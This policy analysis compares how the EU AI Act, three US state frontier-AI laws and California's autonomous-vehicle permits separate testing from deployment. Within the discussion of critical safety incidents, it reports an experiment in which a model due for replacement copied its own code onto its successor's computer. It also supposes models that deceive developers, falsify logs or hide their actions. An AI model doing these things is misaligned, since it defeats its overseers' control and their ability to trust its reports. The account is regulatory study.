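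Few firms can choose this route yet. Every member state originally had to have a sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox in operation, hosting 12 high-risk systems. Sixteen countries had not announced any plans. The Commission published draft common rules for sandboxes in December 2025 but had not adopted them by April 2026, which left national authorities to design their own. Marcelin warns that differences in authorities' resources may make some sandboxes stricter than others, and that companies may pick the most lenient.

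On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields. The sandboxes allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The agreement is a recommendation, so it does not change the conditions in the AI Act.

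### What the Omnibus changed for products and vehicles

Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses in Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to high-risk systems in products covered by the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Other rules on testing those products still apply, so the maker of an AI diagnostic device must satisfy medical device law as well as Article 60.

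Section B of Annex I lists laws on other products, including motor vehicles and aircraft. The Omnibus moved machinery there from Section A. Most of the AI Act does not apply to these products directly. The EU plans to write similar requirements into the laws that govern them.

The Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world testing of Section B products. Those that allow it must adopt a framework of rules, alone or together, and notify the Commission before using it. Their authorities must also remove practical obstacles to testing, including procedures that restrict access to public infrastructure. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission had originally proposed written agreements between itself and interested member states, so the final version leaves more to national governments. The Commission expected wider real-world testing to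 benefit the car industry in particular.

Article 60a requires a framework to include most of the conditions in Article 60(4). Points (d) to (j) apply, including the time limit, informed consent and qualified oversight, as do Article 60's rules on incidents and liability. Article 60a omits the conditions on plan submission, plan approval, registration and reversibility.

The first two have a substitute, because the tester and the authority must agree on a testing plan. This is stricter than Article 60 in one respect, since the authority's silence does not count as agreement. Registration and reversibility have no substitute. The recital on Article 60a does not explain why, but lawmakers probably dropped reversibility because physical actions, such as a car braking too late, cannot be undone. They could still have kept the requirement that people be able to disregard the system's decisions,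 as a safety driver does by taking the wheel. National frameworks can add such a rule, and Article 60a requires them to ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

Parliament and Council do not seem to have fully reconciled Article 60a with the rest of the Act. Under Article 61, participants must be given the test's registration number and told how to request a reversal of the system's output, but Article 60a requires neither registration nor reversibility. It is also unclear whom a car company would have to ask for consent. Passengers clearly take part in a road test, but pedestrians and other drivers do so only in a very loose sense.

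Article 3(57) has a similar gap, because it still protects only tests that meet the conditions of Article 57 or 60. A test under a national framework therefore has no express protection from counting as a release. This may matter little in practice, because the AI Act's duties on providers do not apply directly to Section B products. Whether a prototype car is on the market, for example, depends mainly on vehicle law.

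### General-purpose agents

The most important limit on Article 60 is that it covers only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent under evaluation usually is not one. Annex III lists particular uses, so an agent would qualify if its developer offers it for screening job applicants, but generally not if the developer offers it for writing software or browsing the web, however capable it is. The developer of an agent that does not qualify cannot volunteer for the procedure, and an authority has no basis under Article 60 for approving the developer's plan.

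Many agentic evaluations would also fit poorly within Article 3(57)'s definition of real-world testing, which involves trying a system for its intended purpose and checking that it conforms to the Act. An evaluation may instead measure whether an agent can do something its developer never wants customers to use it for, such as breaking into a computer.

Sandboxes are open to a wider range of systems, since Article 57 refers to "innovative AI systems" and does not require them to be high-risk. In principle, an agent developer could therefore test in one. If a company builds an agent on its own general-purpose model, the natural host is the AI Office, which may set up an EU-level sandbox under the Omnibus. The Commission expected in its proposal that this sandbox would open in 2028, but the final text does not require the AI Office to create it and gives no date.

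Article 2(8) keeps real-world tests within the Act whether or not the system is high-risk. But outside a sandbox, the Act does not require the developer of an ordinary general-purpose agent to submit a testing plan, obtain consent from the people the test may affect, or ensure that the agent's actions can be reversed.

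## How California, New York and Illinois define deployment of frontier models

The EU's procedure for real-world tests leaves out most general-purpose agents, but three American state laws cover the models those agents run on. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to companies that train frontier models, whatever the models are for. Under all three, a developer deploys a model by giving someone else access to it, with an exception for testing. Only SB 53 is in force in December 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has postponed two of its main requirements for a further year.

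Each law covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to. The strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a business that only uses other companies' models, or builds products on them, is not a frontier developer.

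### The two halves of "deploy"

Under California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available for even one third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Unlike the EU AI Act's definition of making available on the market, this definition doesn't mention commercial activity.

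The second half of the definition excludes access that a developer gives a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". New York's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present wording, repeats both halves. Illinois's SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds "researching" to the excluded purposes.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco gives an outside firm access to a newly trained model before launch, so that the firm can test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The firm is a third party, but giving it access is not deployment because the primary purpose is evaluation. Minor other uses are allowed, so the access would still not be deployment if a tester also used the model to edit the firm's report.

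The extra word in Illinois could matter to academics. A university group studying how the model represents grammar, without measuring its performance, might not be "evaluating" it in California, but would clearly be researching it in Illinois. A chemist who uses the model to study proteins would not fit the exclusion in any of the three states, because the research is about proteins rather than the model.

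A beta customer is harder to classify. Suppose a law firm gets early access on condition that it reports faults, and its lawyers use the model to draft contracts for clients. The developer wants feedback while the lawyers want contracts, and the laws don't specify whose purpose counts. Their wording concerns making the model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose counts, but any developer could claim that it mainly wanted feedback. A court would probably consider the arrangement itself, including whether the law firm pays, how many other customers have the same access and whether the developer acts on the fault reports. A month of unpaid access for one firm might count as an evaluation, but paid access for five hundred firms would not, even if the developer calls the programme a beta.

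The developer's own employees are not a third party, so giving them the model is never deployment, even if thousands of them rely on it for years. It is less clear whether a sister company is a third party, because the laws define "affiliate" but use the term only to add up a group's revenue.

A company can also make money from a model without deploying it. For example, the San Francisco developer could keep the model to itself and use it to write software for clients, who would receive the software but not access to the model. The EU AI Act, by contrast, may apply when people in the Union use a system's output.

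### The report due at deployment

Deployment triggers one main duty, which is to publish a transparency report. A frontier developer must post the report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

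A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document companies often publish with a new model. Illinois requires the summaries in machine-readable form.

No state official has to approve the report or the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A large developer may publish worrying results and release the model on the same day, unless its own framework rules that out.

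The law firm's classification matters because of the deadline. If the developer treats the firm as an evaluator and a court later disagrees, the report will have been due before the lawyers first logged in. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for missing the deadline.

### Duties that cover internal use

The three laws regulate internal use but do not call it deployment. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms.

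None of the laws defines "extensively". A coding agent that writes most of a company's software would presumably qualify, while one that six engineers try for a week would not. In practice, the developer can decide many cases in between when it writes the framework. However, the word applies only to the review before a decision. The requirement to describe how the company manages risks from internal use applies even when that use is not extensive.

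Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

Because the laws require a summary of "any assessment", a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The laws close much of this gap indirectly, because the framework has to explain how the developer assesses the risks of internal use, and a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty. But the developer still decides how often and how thoroughly to assess these risks.

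The public cannot obtain these summaries through public records requests because, according to SB 53's closing findings, disclosure could threaten public safety. Outsiders can therefore read a company's general approach to internal risks in its framework, but if the company never releases a model, they may never learn what it found about that model.

### Duties that apply before anyone uses the model

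A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, whether or not it has deployed anything. The framework covers internal use of models, as well as how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, addresses those capabilities, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

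The framework must also describe how the developer protects the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of unreleased models from unauthorised changes or transfer by its own staff or outsiders. The laws require the developer to follow the practices it describes, but they don't set a security standard.

The duty to report incidents also applies whether or not a developer has deployed its model. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use.

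The laws may leave a gap during a company's first sufficiently large training run. The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the run, but the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so an incident halfway through might not yet involve a frontier model. This matters less for established developers, which already have frontier models and, if they are large, a framework.

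New York and Illinois require a filing that California does not. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, but need not cover the safety of its models. Each state also charges large developers for the cost of running the system.

The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, so it might reach developers outside California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's clause still covers internal use, because a model that only the staff of a Manhattan office can use is operating in the state. The RAISE Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models. SB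 53 has no equivalent exemption.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three laws define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes a copy, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
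4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the way it happens must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did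 it.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Three of the four branches require harm that has already happened. The first does not apply if thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model and nobody is hurt, and the third does not apply if an agent escapes its developer's control but only destroys data. The second branch could cover destroyed data, but on the most natural reading only if the damage exceeds $1 billion, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of harm on that scale. The word "materialization" in the statutes makes it hard to argue that any harm is enough once the model has done something on the list, since a risk of a billion-dollar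 loss has hardly materialised when the loss is $10,000.

The fourth branch does not require injury or damage, and its exception is the only part of the definition that mentions evaluations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. The researchers had designed the experiment to test whether a model would scheme in this way. Under the exception, a developer that ran the same experiment today would not have to report the result. Without it, companies that test thoroughly for deception would have to file many more reports than companies that don't test for it.

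The exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deception. If a model falsifies its activity logs during a test of programming skill, or an agent hides its actions during a test of hacking ability, the exception does not apply, and the developer has to decide whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception must also be directed against the developer. A model that tricks a stranger into revealing a password does not meet this condition unless it also deceives the developer.

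SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a second, slightly wider definition of an incident. It includes unauthorised access to weights that results in property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. The wider definition does not extend the duty to report, but it affects which employees the law protects, because protection covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. Illinois protects the same group but uses its ordinary definition, and the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

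### Deadlines, penalties and audits

The three laws differ more in their deadlines and enforcement than in their definitions.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
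| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
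| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| State's first public report on incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 | Due by 1 January 2029 |

The 24-hour disclosure goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, such as the police. The civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. In New York and Illinois, the penalty for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day.

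Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. It also assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to test the model. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Because the framework covers internal use, outside auditors will regularly check how large developers handle models they have not released.

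Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that in Illinois the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules begin in 2027 and the framework and audits in 2028. The Act gives no later date for transparency reports, so these are also due from 2027. They must summarise assessments that a large developer made under its framework, although Illinois doesn't require it to have a framework until 2028. In practice, most large developers will already have one because of SB 53.

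Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, since the leading developers will offer their models in all three states. If so, a developer will probably follow the strictest version of each rule. From January 2027, that would mean investigating a possible incident within three days, although California allows fifteen.

### Earlier bills that covered a developer's own use

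Legislators in California and New York had first passed bills with a wider reach. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, required a developer, before starting to train a model, to protect it against intruders, build the ability to shut it down completely and adopt a written safety protocol. The developer had more duties before releasing the model or using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance.

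SB 1047 therefore treated much internal use like a release. If the San Francisco developer's staff had begun writing production code with the model, those duties would already have applied. The bill would also have prohibited such use, or a release, if it carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks. The word "exclusively" made the bill's exception for testing narrower than today's. It would not have covered an employee who tested the model while doing ordinary work. Under the present laws, only the "primary" purpose matters, and only when a third party has access.

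The exception seems to have solved a practical problem. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) summarises a June 2024 version of the bill that required developers to assess a model's dangers before "using" it. Read literally, the requirement was impossible to meet, because developers have to run a model to find out what it does. The final text, from August, let them run a model to evaluate it.

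SB 1047 also defined incidents more broadly, including the escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but it did not have to hurt anyone. The definition made no exception for evaluations. In the June version, developers had 72 hours to report an incident.

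Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The newsletter calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. A law built around disclosure would not prohibit any uses, so it had less need to define which were too dangerous.

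The legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes and attributes them to "opposition concerns." An earlier version would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, but the final law requires confidential summaries instead. Legislators also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Trade groups opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

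New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "deploy" to include both using a frontier model and making it available to others, except as reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate it. A developer had to have a safety protocol in place before deploying a model, and could not deploy it if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in SB 1047, using a model only inside the company was enough to trigger these duties. The bill applied to fewer models in one respect, because it required computing costs above $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

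Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's bill only if legislators rewrote it. In her memorandum, she objected that the original text imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also points to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul's opening proposal matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stricter terms back in. She signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

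Hochul's stated objection was to vagueness rather than to regulating internal use. New York may have adopted the narrower meaning of "deploy" simply because it came with the rest of California's text. The change removed a ban on certain uses but added regular, confidential summaries of the risks developers find from internal use. Illinois then started from the same template and restored the audits that California had dropped.

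### Who can change the definitions

California's codified definitions matched those in the enacted bill as of May 2026, according to a copy stored by CounselStack. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to consider whether "deploy" should include internal use, or whether "critical safety incident" should cover more near misses.

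New York has given its regulator more freedom. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the companion to S. 8828, shows that the new office may adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could not change the statutory definition of "deploy", but it could probably ask developers for information about events that fall short of a critical safety incident, unless federal law overrides state law.

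## Permits for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles

The state frontier laws let a developer test a model without permission, but California requires a company to get a permit before it tests an autonomous vehicle on a public road, even if only its own engineers are on board. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Carrying passengers for money also requires permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

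The California DMV began consulting on a revision of its rules in April 2025 and changed the draft twice in response to comments, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The new rules received final approval on 28 April 2026. They allow heavy autonomous trucks on the state's roads for the first time, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

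### How California defines the two stages

The California DMV's testing rules, in the *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 of its regulations, define testing as the operation of an autonomous vehicle on public roads by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees "for the purpose of assessing, demonstrating, and validating" its automated driving system. Driving on a private track therefore doesn't count as testing and needs no DMV permit.

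California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 defines deployment as any use of an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside a testing programme the DMV has approved. The definition doesn't mention customers or sales. Read literally, it covers engineers who take a prototype onto the street without a testing permit, even if they only want to find faults.

A company therefore gains less by calling something a test than it would under the EU AI Act or the frontier laws, because it needs a permit either way and the label only determines which one. Tests require a permit because they take place on public roads, where a prototype that fails to brake is equally dangerous to a pedestrian whether an engineer or a customer is inside. California does not require the consent of pedestrians or other drivers and protects them mainly through conditions on the company. Article 60a of the EU AI Act leaves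 unclear whether such consent is required.

The rules apply only to autonomous vehicles, which they define using a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but a human must supervise it constantly. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions and may signal a human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is built for. Level 5 has no such limits. California's permits cover Levels 3 to 5.

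### Testing with a safety driver

Before the company puts a vehicle on public roads, it must test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble those roads as closely as practicable, and reasonably conclude that the vehicle is safe to operate there. It must also give the DMV a description of its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV removed the word "completed" from its draft definition of the term because manufacturers keep revising the document throughout a system's life.

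A test driver must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the road and the system, and be able to take control immediately. The driver must have held a licence for three years without causing a crash that injured anyone, and must have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must train its drivers, including in how to recover from hazardous situations.

The company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. The permit lasts two years and costs $3,600 for up to ten vehicles and twenty drivers.

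Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but the company may not accept payment for the ride from them or anyone else. For cars, this rule settles whether a test still counts as a test when the volunteer pays, a question that also came up with the delivery robot.

### Testing without a driver

Before removing the safety driver, the company must complete 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a driver on board, across the whole operational design domain. The minimum is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, of which up to 400,000 may be outside California. The vehicle must be Level 4 or 5, and the company must keep its permit for testing with a driver.

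Permission covers a particular operational design domain. If the company wants to test in a new area, at different hours or more than 15 miles per hour faster, it has to apply again and show at least 25,000 miles of testing with a driver. It must also tell local authorities which roads it will use, when testing will start and how many vehicles it will send. The rules do not let cities veto the testing.

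The California DMV distinguishes two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time, while a remote assistant gives the vehicle information or a new goal and leaves the driving to the system. Remote drivers need a DMV permit and a driving record as clean as a test driver's, while assistants need an ordinary driver's licence and training. Both drivers and assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle.

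The company must also publish a plan for emergency crews that includes how to disconnect the vehicle's power and where to cut its body to free passengers. Since July 2026, applicants with light vehicles have had to certify that staff will answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area off limits during an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

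### Deployment

An applicant for a deployment permit must complete 50,000 test miles in the mode it wants to deploy, so a driverless taxi company needs at least 100,000 miles in total. A driverless heavy truck needs one million. The company submits a safety case, certifies that it considers the vehicles safe, and again shows that it can pay $5 million in damages. The DMV approves the application only if the testing convinces it that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the DMV must also give the public 30 days' notice.

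The required 50,000 test miles are too few to show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a car with ten times that death rate would still have about a 99.4% chance of completing the test miles without a death. A company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its system's death rate was no worse than average. The required miles can reveal common faults, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rare ones.

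Some duties continue after the company sells a car. It must teach buyers what the system can and cannot do, and it may not let the system drive on public roads until the car has the latest validated safety updates.

| | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Trained test driver | None required | Depends on the system |
| Prior miles on public roads, light vehicles | None | 50,000 with a driver | 50,000 under the matching testing permit |
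| Fares | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed with CPUC permission |
| Regular reports | Monthly: miles, system failures, hard braking | Monthly: miles, immobilisations, hard braking | Quarterly: miles, plus system failures (Level 3) or immobilisations (Levels 4 and 5) |
| Usual notice before suspension | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Duration | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable | No fixed end |

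An immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the driverless vehicle or drives it away. Monthly reports on miles, failures and immobilisations are due around the middle of the following month, and monthly reports on hard braking are due by the 30th. Testing therefore requires more frequent reporting than deployment, whereas most AI laws do the reverse.

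After a crash, the company sends the DMV the same report it must file with the federal road safety regulator, by the same deadline. The vehicle must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before the collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue the company a notice when its vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority.

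The DMV can suspend or revoke any of the permits if the company lets its insurance lapse, breaks the rules, fails to answer a request for information or creates an unreasonable risk. If there is an imminent hazard, the DMV can act without waiting for the notice period. It can also suspend a deployment permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information or the driving system is under an open federal recall. The 2026 rules add milder measures, such as limiting the fleet's size, its hours or the weather it may operate in, or requiring a person on board.

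### Permission to carry passengers

A company with a DMV permit still needs any other licence its business requires. To run a taxi service, it needs a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, the kind that limousine firms hold, and authorisation to use autonomous vehicles. The commission's 2018 decision set up two pilot programmes, one for rides with a driver in the vehicle and one for rides without, according to the order that opened the CPUC's latest rulemaking. Companies in the pilots could not charge fares. A 2020 decision set the conditions for charging them.

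The same service can therefore be at different stages with the two agencies. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, received a deployment permit from the DMV in September 2021 but could not charge for driverless rides until the CPUC approved its service in June 2022. More recently, the CPUC approved a filing by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 14 August 2026, more than six months after Waymo first submitted it (CPUC, 2026).

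The commission's latest rulemaking, opened in August 2025, includes driver-assistance systems and personally owned autonomous vehicles in its scope (CPUC, 2025). CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a commissioner's proposal of 4 September 2026, addresses the first group of issues. It has no legal force unless the commission votes to adopt it.

### Uber in San Francisco and Arizona

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. Each car had an Uber employee at the wheel. State law defined autonomous technology as technology that could drive a vehicle without a human actively controlling or monitoring it, and Uber argued that its cars did not qualify because they needed someone to monitor them.

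Uber's reading had some support in the text, but it would have made the permit system nearly useless. Companies put safety drivers in prototypes because the prototypes cannot yet be trusted to drive alone. If cars that needed monitoring fell outside the law, companies could test their least reliable prototypes without a permit and would need one only once the technology worked well.

The DMV demanded that Uber stop, and a week later it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor had publicly welcomed them, and obtained a California permit in March 2017. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* for driverless testing, which took effect in 2018, defined autonomous mode as applying "with or without a natural person actively supervising". Under the DMV's current rules, having a person monitor the vehicle also does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle.

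On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was on.

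The board blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight. Arizona had not required a testing permit. Its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and Uber let its California permit lapse at the end of the month.

A permit of the kind California then issued probably would not have prevented the crash, since Uber held one by 2018 and was testing with a driver as California required. But the crash supports regulating tests according to where they happen. The car was carrying no customer and its operator worked for Uber, yet it killed someone with no connection to the company. The crash also showed how much drivered testing depends on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving. California now requires a safety case even for drivered tests, which gives the DMV a chance to ask how a company will deal with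 that problem.

### The suspension of Cruise's permits

By the autumn of 2023, Cruise was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It concluded that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had initially shown it footage that ended before the dragging, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash to the federal road safety regulator and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped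 funding the robotaxi business the following month.

Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver, so the suspension moved it back to an earlier stage instead of ending its work in the state. The DMV could do this within about three weeks because Cruise needed the agency's permission to operate. The case also exposed a weakness in the DMV's oversight, which depended on the company for evidence about what its car had done. To address this, the 2026 rules give the DMV a formal process for demanding video and other information, and it can suspend companies that fail to answer.

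The DMV had sought a partial restriction on Cruise before it gained the formal power to impose one. In August 2023, after other crashes, it asked the company to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed.

### Whether Tesla's software is a driver aid or a system under test

Tesla began sending a "beta" version of its Full Self-Driving software to selected customers in October 2020. "Beta" usually means that a product is still being tested. But under California's definition, only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees can test an autonomous vehicle. If Tesla's cars were autonomous, their use by ordinary customers would have counted as deployment without a permit.

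Tesla told the DMV that the software was a Level 2 driver aid, which needs no autonomous-vehicle permit. The agency accepted this at first, then told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. The DMV has not since required Tesla to get a permit for customers' supervised driving.

The question became more pressing when Tesla started carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The electric-transport news site Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla obtained a charter-party carrier permit in March 2025 for a service with human drivers. In a filing to the CPUC, Tesla (2026) argued that Level 2 vehicles should remain outside the commission's autonomous-vehicle programmes because state law does not classify them as autonomous.

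A senior CPUC official took the same view in March 2026. According to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*, the official considered the person behind the wheel a driver, not a safety monitor, and compared the service to an Uber driver using supervised automation. Tesla therefore does not have to give the commission the trip data that autonomous services must report. These data include miles travelled and times a vehicle is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

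A supervised Tesla steers itself while a human watches and intervenes, as Uber's test cars did in 2016. The legal difference is mainly what the company designed the system to do. Uber was developing a car that would drive alone, whereas Tesla says its current product always requires human supervision.

The DMV's 2026 definition makes that distinction harder to maintain. It covers vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, and lets the agency use demonstrations, media coverage and other regulators' reports to decide whether a vehicle qualifies. Tesla has long said it wants its cars to drive themselves. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, by adding those cars to its robotaxi fleet within limited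 areas.

Tesla has a good reply, however. Under the same definition, the DMV must consider whether the vehicle has features that meet Level 3 or above "when engaged", which suggests judging the software as it works now, not as a later version might. The statute also excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive without human monitoring, and a regulation cannot override a statute. On the present text, Tesla's classification is defensible for supervised driving by customers. It is weaker when Tesla's own staff drive and the company uses their trips to develop a driverless service, because this comes close to the definition of testing.

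The DMV's separate case against Tesla's marketing fits the view that the cars are not autonomous. On 16 December 2025, the California DMV announced that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the DMV reduced the penalty and gave the company time to comply (Electrek, 2026).

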